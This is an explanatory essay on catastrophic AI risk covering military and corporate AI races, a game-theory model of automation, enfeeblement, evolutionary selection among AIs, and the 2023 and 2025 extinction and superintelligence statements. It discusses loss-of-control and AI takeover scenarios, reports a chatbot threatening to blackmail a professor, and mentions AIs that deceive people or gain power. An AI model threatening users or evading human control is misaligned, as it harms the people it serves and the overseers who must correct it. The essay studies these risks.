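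By 2023, armed forces had already taken some steps in this direction. An AI had beaten an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. In Libya in March 2020, a drone probably attacked retreating fighters without human oversight. A 2014 leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a program that would block cyberattacks automatically and might later strike back. These examples show that armed forces will automate particular tasks, but they are weaker evidence that governments would let AI decide when to go to war.

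*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns above all of a *flash war*, in which automated systems attack and counter-attack before anyone can intervene. The name comes from the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another's sales and wiped a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. Share prices soon recovered, but the deaths in a flash war could not be undone. A false alarm in one country might be enough to start one. That country's systems would respond with a real attack, which the other country's systems would correctly detect and retaliate against.

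People have prevented this kind of mistake before. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported several incoming American nuclear missiles. Protocol required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to treat the warning as genuine, but he judged it a false alarm and didn't pass it on. A rare technical fault had caused the warning. An AI that followed the protocol could have started a nuclear war.

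However, Petrov's case doesn't show that countries will replace people like him. The pressure to automate retaliation is strongest if an enemy's first strike could destroy a country's ability to respond, as officials fear in the paper's story about automated warfare. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can wait, check whether a warning is real, and still retaliate. It would lose little by promising, as the paper recommends, that a human will always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The argument from speed is more convincing for missile defence and cyberattacks, where a delay of seconds can matter.

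Automation could also make wars more likely. A government that sends robots instead of soldiers won't have to justify soldiers' deaths to the public. AI could make it harder to tell who carried out a cyberattack, so the victim might retaliate against the wrong country. If weapons are changing quickly, each side may wrongly believe it would win.

### Risking extinction to avoid defeat

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that leaders might knowingly accept a risk of extinction. They imagine military leaders who believe that making their weapons more autonomous carries a 10% chance of losing control over superhuman AIs, while holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. Many leaders regard war as a struggle for survival, so they might prefer the 10% risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly predicts that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit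 risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

The overview's example treats a 10% chance of losing control as a 10% chance of extinction, though the overview says only that losing control *could* lead to extinction. If only half of such losses of control killed everyone, the risk of extinction would be 5%.

The example also describes only one side's choice. A two-player game can illustrate what happens when both sides reason this way, using some numbers from the overview and some invented ones.

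Suppose two countries are about to fight, and each must decide whether to automate its armed forces. Each country's automation carries an independent 10% risk of human extinction. If only one country automates, it loses the war 1% of the time and its rival loses 99% of the time. If both or neither automate, each loses half the time. Defeat is half as bad as extinction, so extinction costs 1 and defeat costs 0.5. Each country's expected cost is

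$$P(\text{extinction}) + P(\text{no extinction}) \times P(\text{defeat}) \times 0.5$$

If neither country automates, each has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If both automate, humanity's chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so each country's expected loss is 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.39. If only one automates, its expected loss is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.10, and its rival's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.55.

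| | B refrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A: 0.25, B: 0.25 | A: 0.55, B: 0.10 |
| **A automates** | A: 0.10, B: 0.55 | A: 0.39, B: 0.39 |

If B refrains, automating reduces A's cost from 0.25 to 0.10. If B automates, automating reduces A's cost from 0.55 to 0.39. So A should automate whatever it expects B to do, and the same is true of B. Both end up with a cost of 0.39 when they could have had 0.25, and the risk of extinction rises from zero to 19%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

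The result depends on the numbers. In the table below, each row changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Value in the game | Automating is best whatever the rival does if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk from each side's automation | 10% | below about 25% |
| Cost of defeat (extinction = 1) | 0.5 | above about 0.20 |
| Chance that the only side to automate loses | 1% | below about 33% |
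| Chance that there is a war at all | 100% | above about 41% |

The overview's example assumes a war, which makes the chance of war easy to overlook. Leaders who thought war was only 30% likely would do better not to race, whatever their rival did. They could still be drawn into a race if they overestimated the danger, and it is often hard to find out what a rival intends.

How bad defeat is compared with extinction is partly a moral question. Someone who cared equally about everyone in the world would hardly think one country's defeat was half as bad as human extinction. If defeat is at most a fifth as bad, automating is no longer the best choice in every case. The dilemma is therefore most severe for leaders who care mainly about their own country or about staying in office.

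If automation carried a 35% risk of extinction, both countries would refrain and the total risk would be zero. If researchers then reduced the risk to 20%, both countries would automate and the total risk would be 36%. So making military AI safer could make the world more dangerous, unless countries also agreed to limit its use. Fudenberg and Koh found a similar pattern in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models two firms that decide how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In their model, low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out.

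A flash war doesn't fit the assumption that the two countries' risks are independent, because it happens when one automated army reacts to another. Suppose automation by one country still carried a 10% risk, but automation by both carried a 50% risk. Each would then lose about 0.63 if both automated, which is worse than the loss of 0.55 for a country that refrains while its rival automates. Each country would want to automate first, but to back down if the other had already done so. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. One side might well give way, but if each expects the other to, both automate, which is the worst outcome.

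The game also shows what an arms agreement would need to achieve. Suppose both countries have promised not to automate, and each would automate if it caught the other cheating. A country that cheats loses 0.10 if it gets away with it and 0.39 if its rival finds out in time to catch up. Cheating is worse than keeping the promise if the chance of being caught in time is more than about 50%. So inspections needn't be perfect, but they must detect cheating before the cheat gains a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues think that governments could track advanced AI chips much as they track uranium. That would help them find a large new data centre, but it would be less useful for finding out whether a drone that normally waits for a human's permission can also fire without it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace.

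Real people may not behave like the countries in the game, where it makes no difference who is ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that when people in a race had to choose between Safe and Unsafe development, falling behind pushed them towards Unsafe. If governments behave in the same way, a country that thinks it is losing may be more dangerous than one that thinks it is ahead.

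### What competition does to companies

The corporate race has a similar cause. A developer that tests its products thoroughly will release them later, and a less careful rival may take its customers, so even companies that would prefer to go slowly are likely to hurry. In its newsletter summary of the overview, the Center for AI Safety mentions the common excuse that "if I don't build it, someone else will."

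"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" uses Microsoft as its main AI example. Weeks after the company's chief executive announced the start of a race in February 2023, its new chatbot told a philosophy professor that it could blackmail, threaten and ruin him. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that worrying now about problems the company could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error". His argument makes sense for a chatbot that Microsoft could correct, but it would be disastrous to apply it to an AI that could resist correction.

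To show what competition can do, the authors turn to older industries:

- In the 1960s, Ford was losing customers to foreign carmakers and planned to produce a new model, the Pinto, in only 25 months. Its fuel tank was near the rear bumper and could explode when another car hit it from behind. People died in the fires, and a jury found Ford liable.
- Boeing hurried to bring out a more fuel-efficient aircraft to compete with Airbus. It added software to stabilise the 737 MAX, but did too little testing and pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people.
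- In December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, that belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide. It killed thousands and injured up to half a million. As profits fell, the company had cut spending on maintenance and staff training.

Ford's Pinto and Boeing's 737 MAX resemble an AI race quite closely, since both companies rushed a product to market because of a rival. Bhopal fits less well, because a struggling company that neglects an old factory isn't trying to be first. Still, "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" says that people often blame competitive pressure for that disaster too.

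These cases show that competition can lead companies to take deadly risks, but not how often it does. The paper describes three disasters without comparing them with competitive industries that have good safety records. One such industry is commercial aviation, which Hendrycks took as his model for regulation in the earlier paper. Boeing and Airbus compete, but regulators have to approve their designs, so neither can gain much by ignoring the rules altogether, although the 737 MAX shows that even this system can fail.

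A more important difference is that lawsuits do less to prevent a global catastrophe than to prevent faulty cars. Victims of the Pinto fires could sue Ford, and a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to be careful even if its rivals aren't. But no company can pay full compensation for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. This weakens the Center for AI Safety's proposal to rely partly on legal liability.

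The number of companies may matter as well. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, shows in a model that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. This gives some support to the idea of a single joint project, but such a project would also concentrate power, which the taxonomy lists as a danger under malicious use.

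One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a multi-round survey of 272 experts, argued that there were "very easy things" the industry could do to cool the race. Developers would want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, because the public and regulators would turn against all of them. The participant was less certain about rivalry between countries. This distinction makes sense because a government can set common rules for the companies within its country, but no government can do so for the United States and China.

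### From automation to enfeeblement

Companies also compete by replacing workers. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a firm that refuses to use AI to a clothing company that still uses manual looms. Earlier machines usually made workers more productive, but an AI agent as capable as a human could, by definition, do any new job its arrival created. It could also work day and night, and its owner could run as many copies as the available computers allowed.

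One of the jobs to automate is AI research. The authors imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working 100 times faster than a human, and suggest they might make many decades of progress in a few months. At that speed, each copy would do 25 years of thinking in three months. Progress could be much slower, though, because the copies would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

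Unemployment alone wouldn't mean that humans had lost control. Governments could tax the owners of AI and support everyone else. The authors' deeper worry is *enfeeblement*, in which people depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to run society, and with them the power to govern themselves. They expect it to happen gradually:

1. People hand over simple tasks, then whole departments, because AI does them better and their competitors are doing the same.
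2. Business speeds up until people can't follow it.
3. The only practical way to deal with the problems this causes is to use more AI.
4. With AI doing almost everything, people have little reason to learn difficult skills.
5. When something goes wrong, nobody knows how to take over.

Humans could lose control without any AI rebelling or anyone deciding to give it up. The paper compares the result to the film *WALL-E*, in which machines look after humans who have forgotten how to look after themselves.

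One objection is that people and AIs might work better together, so employers would still need skilled people. For a while this was true in chess, where a human working with a computer could beat a computer alone. The authors reply that chess programs have since improved so much that the human no longer adds anything. The example supports their point about competition, but it also suggests that they exaggerate the loss of skill. Millions of people still study chess because they enjoy it, although they will never beat a computer. Fewer would learn to maintain power stations for fun, so a society that wanted to keep such skills would probably have to pay people to practise them.

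Some early evidence suggests that people lose abilities they stop using. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, cites signs that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage *automation bias*, the tendency to trust what a computer produces without checking it enough. This supports the early part of the slide, where people check less and learn less, but it falls far short of showing that a society would become unable to govern itself.

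*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself disempower humanity, because people may still be able to overrule the systems, replace them, or change the institutions that use them. The loss becomes existential only if it is permanent and people have no realistic way to reverse it. By this standard, a country that had forgotten how to run its railways without AI would have a serious problem, but not an existential one, as long as it could train new engineers. Permanence is the hardest part of the enfeeblement argument to establish, and the support for it is mainly a story.

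### How natural selection became part of the AI race

The overview covers military races, corporate races and the selection argument, in that order, in a single chapter. Hendrycks and colleagues "re-frame" both races as examples of a broader evolutionary trend. Armies and companies replace people with AIs because the AIs perform better, and over many years this could produce a population of competing AIs that nobody controls. They write that "AIs themselves" would win the race, rather than a country or company.

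*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also gives the example of social media. Platforms keep the recommendation algorithms that hold people's attention and drop the ones that don't. A platform that refuses to use addictive algorithms loses users to one that does. This illustrates the selection argument better than the Ford or Boeing examples, because the algorithms vary, the successful ones spread, and the trait that helps them spread harms users.

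Most of the chapter's other evidence concerns companies. To show that humans have only "nominal influence" over which AIs spread, the chapter describes how OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a "capped-profit" structure in 2019, when it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its employees who cared most about safety left to found Anthropic, which later accepted the "necessity of commercialization" too. This history is good evidence that competition can change a company's priorities, but it doesn't show that the AIs these companies sell are becoming harder to control.

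"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" explains how the race could lead to selection that humans can't influence. At first, people choose which AIs to use, and would favour cooperative ones. But as companies give AIs more responsibility, some AIs will choose, modify and develop others. If people can no longer keep up with these choices, customers' preference for obedient AI may stop mattering. So even if the races don't favour uncontrollable AI at first, they could put AIs in charge of the selection. What those AIs would select for is a separate question.

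In its newsletter summary, the Center for AI Safety explains the race without mentioning natural selection, although the overview covers both in the same chapter. It makes a related point when it later discusses AI control, suggesting that AIs that successfully deceive people or gain power may "grow more numerous in our world".

### Whether racing is a separate kind of risk

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls its four categories "proximate causes". A proximate cause is normally the last link in the chain before the harm, and racing is usually further back. Competition plays a part in each of the paper's three main examples of how the risks are connected. In one, a company cuts security spending to keep up, its AI leaks, and a malicious person obtains it. In another, a hurried research team mistakes a more capable AI for a safer one. Development speeds up, which intensifies the race,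 and someone releases a system that nobody can control. In the third, an arms race produces more powerful and more autonomous weapons, so losing control of them would kill more people.

We can test whether racing adds a danger of its own by imagining a world without malicious people, accidents or disobedient AIs. Competition couldn't cause a flash war in that world, because a flash war starts with a malfunction, and it couldn't lead to another case like the Ford Pinto. It could still lead to enfeeblement, because every AI might do exactly what its owner wanted while humanity as a whole lost the ability to govern itself. But enfeeblement doesn't strictly require a race. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says that people would hand over many tasks "out of convenience", and they might do so even if a single company made all the AI.

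The other three categories could also cause a catastrophe without a race. A terrorist cult, for example, could cause one even if it had no competitors. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* illustrates organizational risks with disasters that it says happened under little competitive pressure, such as the Challenger explosion and the Chernobyl meltdown. It also includes a 1979 anthrax leak from a laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. This is a strange choice, because the laboratory belonged to the Soviet military and the leak happened during the Cold War, but the nuclear and space accidents are enough to make the point. Ending the AI race would make accidents less likely, but it wouldn't prevent them all.

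The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) distinguishes risks from "cross-cutting risk factors", which are conditions that contribute to several risks at once. Racing is better described as one of these factors than as a fourth kind of catastrophe.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts risks into three categories, none of which is specific to racing. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control, which covers much of what "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" splits between organizational risks and rogue AIs. Systemic risks are the effects on jobs and human autonomy, which the overview treats as results of the corporate race. The report discusses the pressure to put speed before safety in explaining why AI risks are hard to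 manage.

This arrangement avoids confusing a cause with its effects, but none of the report's eight sections on particular risks is about war between automated armies. The overview's category for races covers that danger and also draws attention to remedies that a list of harms might miss. If a company discovers a safer way to build AI, its rivals may still ignore the discovery because it slows them down. Regulation or an agreement between the companies could change that, but more research on the AI itself might not.

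Other researchers also list racing as a risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* treats "competitive dynamics" as a risk in its own right, but defines it partly by its effect, a greater chance that developers release unsafe systems. One expert in the survey raised their scores after deciding that several kinds of severe harm "can be traced back to" competition. Sienicki and Sienicki count competitive deployment as one of four pathways to disaster, alongside misaligned AI, harmful use and organizational failure. They warn that evidence for one step of a pathway doesn't support the whole pathway, so proof that companies are racing would not show that the race will end in a catastrophe.

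Because the categories overlap, adding their risks together is misleading. Someone who gave each of the four a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and added them to get 8%, would count the leaked AI at least twice, once under racing and again under malicious use. The overlap also makes the paper's boldest claim about racing ambiguous. The claim is that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely reason will be that people failed to work together to end the AI races. This could mean that a race would contribute to more of the possible catastrophes than anything else would. That is plausible, because a race can make all the others more likely, but it doesn't tell us how likely any of them is. It could also mean that the most likely existential catastrophe is a gradual handover of control to AIs that competition has made indispensable. That is a much stronger claim, since it ranks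 the handover above an engineered pandemic or a sudden loss of control over a single system. The paper presents the claim as its authors' own view and gives no probabilities for either version.

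## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* a few weeks before Hendrycks and his co-authors published their four categories of risk. The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention any of the four categories. Hundreds of AI researchers signed the statement, and so did the heads of three companies that were building the most advanced systems.

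### How CAIS gathered the signatures

David Krueger, a computer scientist then at the University of Cambridge, had the idea of using a single sentence. In an interview with Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he describes himself as the statement's initiator. CAIS wrote the text and hosts it on its website.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit that works on AI risk, had published a longer, more specific letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed it, including Elon Musk, but leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected the idea, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*. Hendrycks wanted a statement that people could sign even if they disagreed about the dangers or the remedies. He told Roose (2023),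 in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message.

CAIS first showed the statement to a few well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. From there the statement reached the big AI laboratories, where some employees signed too. CAIS checked each signature by email or through personal contact.

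When the statement came out on 30 May, it had more than 350 signatures, 38 of them from Google DeepMind, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023). TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* later put the total at over 500. The list begins with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The two people who wrote the standard AI textbook also signed, as did Microsoft's chief technology and science officers. The signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China and Russia. Those who did not work on AI included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, a former president of Estonia and the singer Grimes.

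The most conspicuous absence was that of Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in its press release that none of Meta's other leaders had signed either. Musk, who had signed the March letter, was also not on the list when the statement was released.

### Common knowledge

In a preamble, CAIS says it published the statement to make the most severe risks easier to talk about and to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took them seriously.

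A belief is common knowledge when everyone shares it, knows that the others share it, and knows that the others know this. Suppose 60 of the 100 researchers at a company worry about extinction, but each thinks that only two or three colleagues do. Nobody wants to look like a crank, so nobody speaks, and they all take the silence as confirmation that few others are worried. An anonymous survey would show them that there are 60 of them. A public list of names would also show who the others are and that they are willing to say so openly.

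Hendrycks told Roose that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", while many people would admit to concerns in private. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. It helped that Hinton saw the statement early, since nervous researchers could sign after him instead of going first.

The statement made only a fairly modest claim common knowledge, because it includes no probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in 200 could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at one in two. The signatories included both Altman and Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*. Altman's company was trying to build superhuman AI, which Yudkowsky has long argued would kill everyone if built with anything like current methods.

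The headline of CAIS's press release, which described a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", went further than the sentence people had signed. Signatories had agreed about the priority of the risk, but not necessarily about its size. Someone could think AI less dangerous than nuclear weapons but give it equal priority because far fewer people were working on it.

### How much of CAIS's argument the signatories accepted

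DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted on the day of the statement's release that the sentence does not specify what the dangers are, how to reduce them or who should do it. A signatory could therefore reject Hendrycks's evolutionary argument entirely.

Bengio's reasons show how little depends on it. Shortly before the statement came out, CAIS had published a summary of his views on how an AI might come to act against human interests. He described four routes:

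- A malicious person tells it to.
- Its designers specify its goal badly.
- It adopts harmful subgoals on the way to a harmless goal.
- Evolutionary pressure makes AIs more selfish.

Only the last of these is Hendrycks's argument, which DW considered the most distant. Bengio would still have three reasons to sign if that argument were wrong.

Krueger's view is closer to Hendrycks's. He believed that competition was a large part of the problem, although the sentence he proposed doesn't mention it. He told Mattila that AIs might end up ruthlessly pursuing something other than human well-being because people will build them that way, since "that is what is going to be competitive".

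Signing didn't oblige anyone to stop competing, either. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei continued to run rival companies. Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, two co-founders of Musk's company xAI, also signed. According to TIME, CAIS's newsletter warned around the time of the statement that a new AI organisation under Musk would probably increase competition and leave developers less time for safety.

The following week, the Center for AI Safety reported on the statement in its newsletter, then made its argument about racing and natural selection in a separate item. To discuss racing, it used an image from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a crowd stands on a frozen lake with gold and silver on the far shore. Anyone who sprints for the treasure may break the ice and drown, so even a selfish person should walk carefully. CAIS concluded that the need to race was "imaginary", whereas natural selection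 was "unavoidable".

People run on thin ice only if they don't realise how thin it is. If AI development is like that, a public warning from the leading experts could do a lot of good by itself, because companies would slow down once they believed it. But if AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that can arise between two armies, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, so they could all believe the warning and keep racing. CAIS introduced the item by comparing AI development to overfishing and traffic jams, where knowing about the problem has rarely been enough to solve it.

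### What Hendrycks told the press

Hendrycks said more in the press release and in interviews than the signatories had agreed to. In the release, he listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as "immediate AI risks" and urged governments and the industry to confront the threat to human existence as well. The release didn't mention competition between companies, and it treated the loss of human power as a current problem, whereas his paper on natural selection describes it as the end result of that process.

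He also said that people needed to have "the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb". The comparison is awkward because those scientists went on to build the bomb. He added that the world had cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

He told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). An email to CBS described "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks", including the use of AI to create bioweapons (Bova, 2023, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*). CAIS itself then divided the risks into eight categories, which covered personalised disinformation, complete dependence on machines and artificial minds that evolve beyond human control (Los Angeles Times, 2023, *Prominent AI leaders warn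 of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology*). Readers could therefore easily find an explanation of how AI might cause an extinction, but it came from CAIS rather than the signatories.

### Objections to the statement

Many critics suspected the company leaders of using the statement to advertise their products. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for a man like Altman. Warning that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful enough for ordinary business tasks, such as writing a sales report. Such warnings can help sales even if the leaders sincerely believe them. Company leaders who had refused a six-month pause were willing to sign a statement that committed them to nothing. Altman had recently threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned AI law, though he later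 softened the threat.

The executives' interest in promoting their products is a good reason to ignore their signatures, but it doesn't explain the others. The signers included more than 100 professors of AI, most of whom were not selling a chatbot, and Hinton, who had quit his job at Google. Meta's leaders did not sign, although they also had AI models to promote.

Another complaint was that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Politicians can deal with only so many problems at once, and a hypothetical catastrophe is more newsworthy than a biased hiring program. It may also suit companies to discuss what AI might do one day instead of what they are doing now. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected in particular to hearing such warnings from people who had put billions of dollars into AI companies.

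Hendrycks answered that societies can manage several risks at once. The Center for AI Safety also backed proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group that focuses on AI's present effects on society. One would make developers legally liable for harm their systems cause, such as copyright infringement or help with a chemical weapon. Another would let people override an AI's decision when it might do harm. These measures address both present harms and extinction risk, although liability is much better suited to copyright than to extinction. Other measures address only one of the two. Testing hiring software for racial bias, for example, does nothing to prevent an engineered pandemic, so officials with a limited budget would still have to choose.

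The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected a link between the warnings and AI executives' requests for regulation. The Los Angeles Times recalled that Facebook had also asked for regulation, and had a say when the laws were written. Altman already favoured licences for the makers of the largest models. A licence costing $5 million a year would take 0.5% of the revenue of a company that brings in $1 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million. Rules can therefore protect established companies even if they make everyone safer.

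Kantrowitz also called CAIS's funding opaque, and CAIS didn't immediately answer the newspaper's questions about it. But its known early donors were Open Philanthropy and Sam Bankman-Fried, not the companies whose leaders signed. CAIS also criticised those companies in the same newsletter in which it celebrated the signatures. It criticised Microsoft for letting its chatbot threaten users, and OpenAI for connecting ChatGPT to email and online shopping days after the company's own head of alignment had warned against "scrambling" to put such models everywhere. A statement with no proposals can't favour anyone by itself. Laws that follow it could still protect incumbents, which is a reason to examine each proposed law carefully, including any that cites the statement.

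Mattila has a different worry about government power. He thinks that people who want to restrict basic freedoms must first explain how AI would cause a catastrophe, though he doesn't deny that it could. When he put this to Krueger in 2026, Krueger admitted that "we do not actually know" and asked him to imagine AI in charge of weapons, factories and the supply of everything people need, with robots building more robots. Mattila wondered how AI could take over a remote village with hardly any technology, given how good people are at resisting it. Krueger replied that people who refuse AI will lose power to those who use it, but that the users won't really hold that power because they will have handed their decisions to AI.

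This answer is more specific than anything in the 2023 statement, and it depends heavily on competition. If people could refuse AI without falling behind, they could keep control. A signatory who doubts that competition is that severe would need another answer to Mattila's question.

A final objection is that a list of names is not evidence. Researchers who build AI aren't necessarily good at predicting its effects, and a climate scientist or a pop singer has no special knowledge of the subject. We also don't know how many people saw the sentence and declined to sign it. Signatures from 350 researchers would be impressive in a field of 500, but much less so in a field of 50,000. Not all the signatories decided independently, either. Being able to sign after Hinton made it easier for people to speak up, which also makes their signatures count for less as independent judgements. Hinton himself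 had recently changed his mind about when AI might become smarter than people, which he once thought was at least 30 to 50 years away.

The list of signatories is, however, the right kind of evidence against the belief that only a few eccentrics worried about extinction. It also gives outsiders, who can't examine every alarming claim they hear, a reason to examine the arguments for this one. But CAIS overstated what the list showed when its press release described the coalition as "establishing" that extinction from AI was one of the world's most important problems. The signatures showed that several hundred people, some of them leading experts, thought so. Others, including LeCun, who didn't sign, disagreed.

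### The call to prohibit superintelligence

Governments responded to the statement within days, but Krueger had hoped for more. By January 2026 he wanted an international ban on developing more powerful AI. In the sentence he proposed in 2023, he called reducing the risk of extinction "a global priority". In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) puts it above all other priorities.

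The next short statement to attract so many famous signatories did call for a ban. The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

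The preamble takes the phrase "common knowledge" from CAIS. Besides making a different demand from the 2023 sentence, the text lists several dangers, including economic obsolescence and disempowerment, and mentions extinction last. It also describes the signatories as opponents of a "rush to superintelligence", which is close to the claim about racing, but it does not mention natural selection.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | CAIS statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
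|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | CAIS | Future of Life Institute |
| Demand | Pause work on the largest models | None beyond making the risk a priority | Prohibit superintelligence |
| Duration | Six months | None | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |

Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed both the CAIS statement and the new one. People from well outside the field also signed the new statement, including Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) does not list any of the three AI company chiefs who signed in 2023 among the new statement's signatories. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had counted 134,015 signatures. Members of the public could sign,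 so the total measures public support rather than expert opinion.

The institute also published a poll of Americans, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current, unregulated pace of development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the 95% must include people with no opinion and people who would be content with a regulated race.

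Russell said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. This is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition" and with the condition of public support, which isn't a safety measure. The scientific condition could also take a very long time to meet, since the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award didn't all agree on even the 22-word statement of 2023.

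The new statement called for a ban on superintelligence, so it met an objection that did not apply to the CAIS sentence. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that only a global organisation with nearly unchecked power could enforce such a ban, and that such an organisation might be worse than the danger. The exchange appears in Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can agree on a goal first and then work out a plan. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which campaigners opposed before anyone had agreed on definitions of "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to enforce. He has a point, because one country can ban child labour within its borders even if its neighbours don't, whereas a ban on superintelligence fails if a single developer anywhere ignores it.

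CAIS didn't organise the 2025 statement. In *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, it welcomed the breadth of the coalition and contrasted the new call for action with its own attempt to build a consensus about the risks, but it didn't say whether Hendrycks or any of his colleagues had signed. That year CAIS was promoting a different policy, set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which rests on "deterrence, nonproliferation, and competition", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

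## How the argument reached governments and legislatures

CAIS's warning of extinction reached governments more widely than its other two claims. The British prime minister and the president of the European Commission both quoted the 2023 statement in major speeches within five months of its release. The claim about racing also appeared in official papers, though officials usually credited it to other authors. They paid almost no attention to the claim about natural selection.

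### Leaders who quoted the statement

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement on social media and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. But in March the government had promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI, which Hayward (2023) called "keenly light touch" in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*. A week after the statement came out, Sunak appeared to accept its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war but said he wanted to avoid "scaremongering", according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023).

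Sunak had already encountered the idea that AI could pose an existential threat before CAIS released its statement. On 24 May, six days before the release, he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A forum post about the government's summary of the talks is titled *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*. The statement may have given him something to quote more than it changed his views.

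Sunak used the quotation in a speech in October, a week before he hosted the AI summit at Bletchley Park. He first warned that humanity could lose control of a "super intelligence" in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" (UK Government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). After the quotation, he said that people needn't lose sleep over this risk "right now", according to the transcript in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*. He also announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

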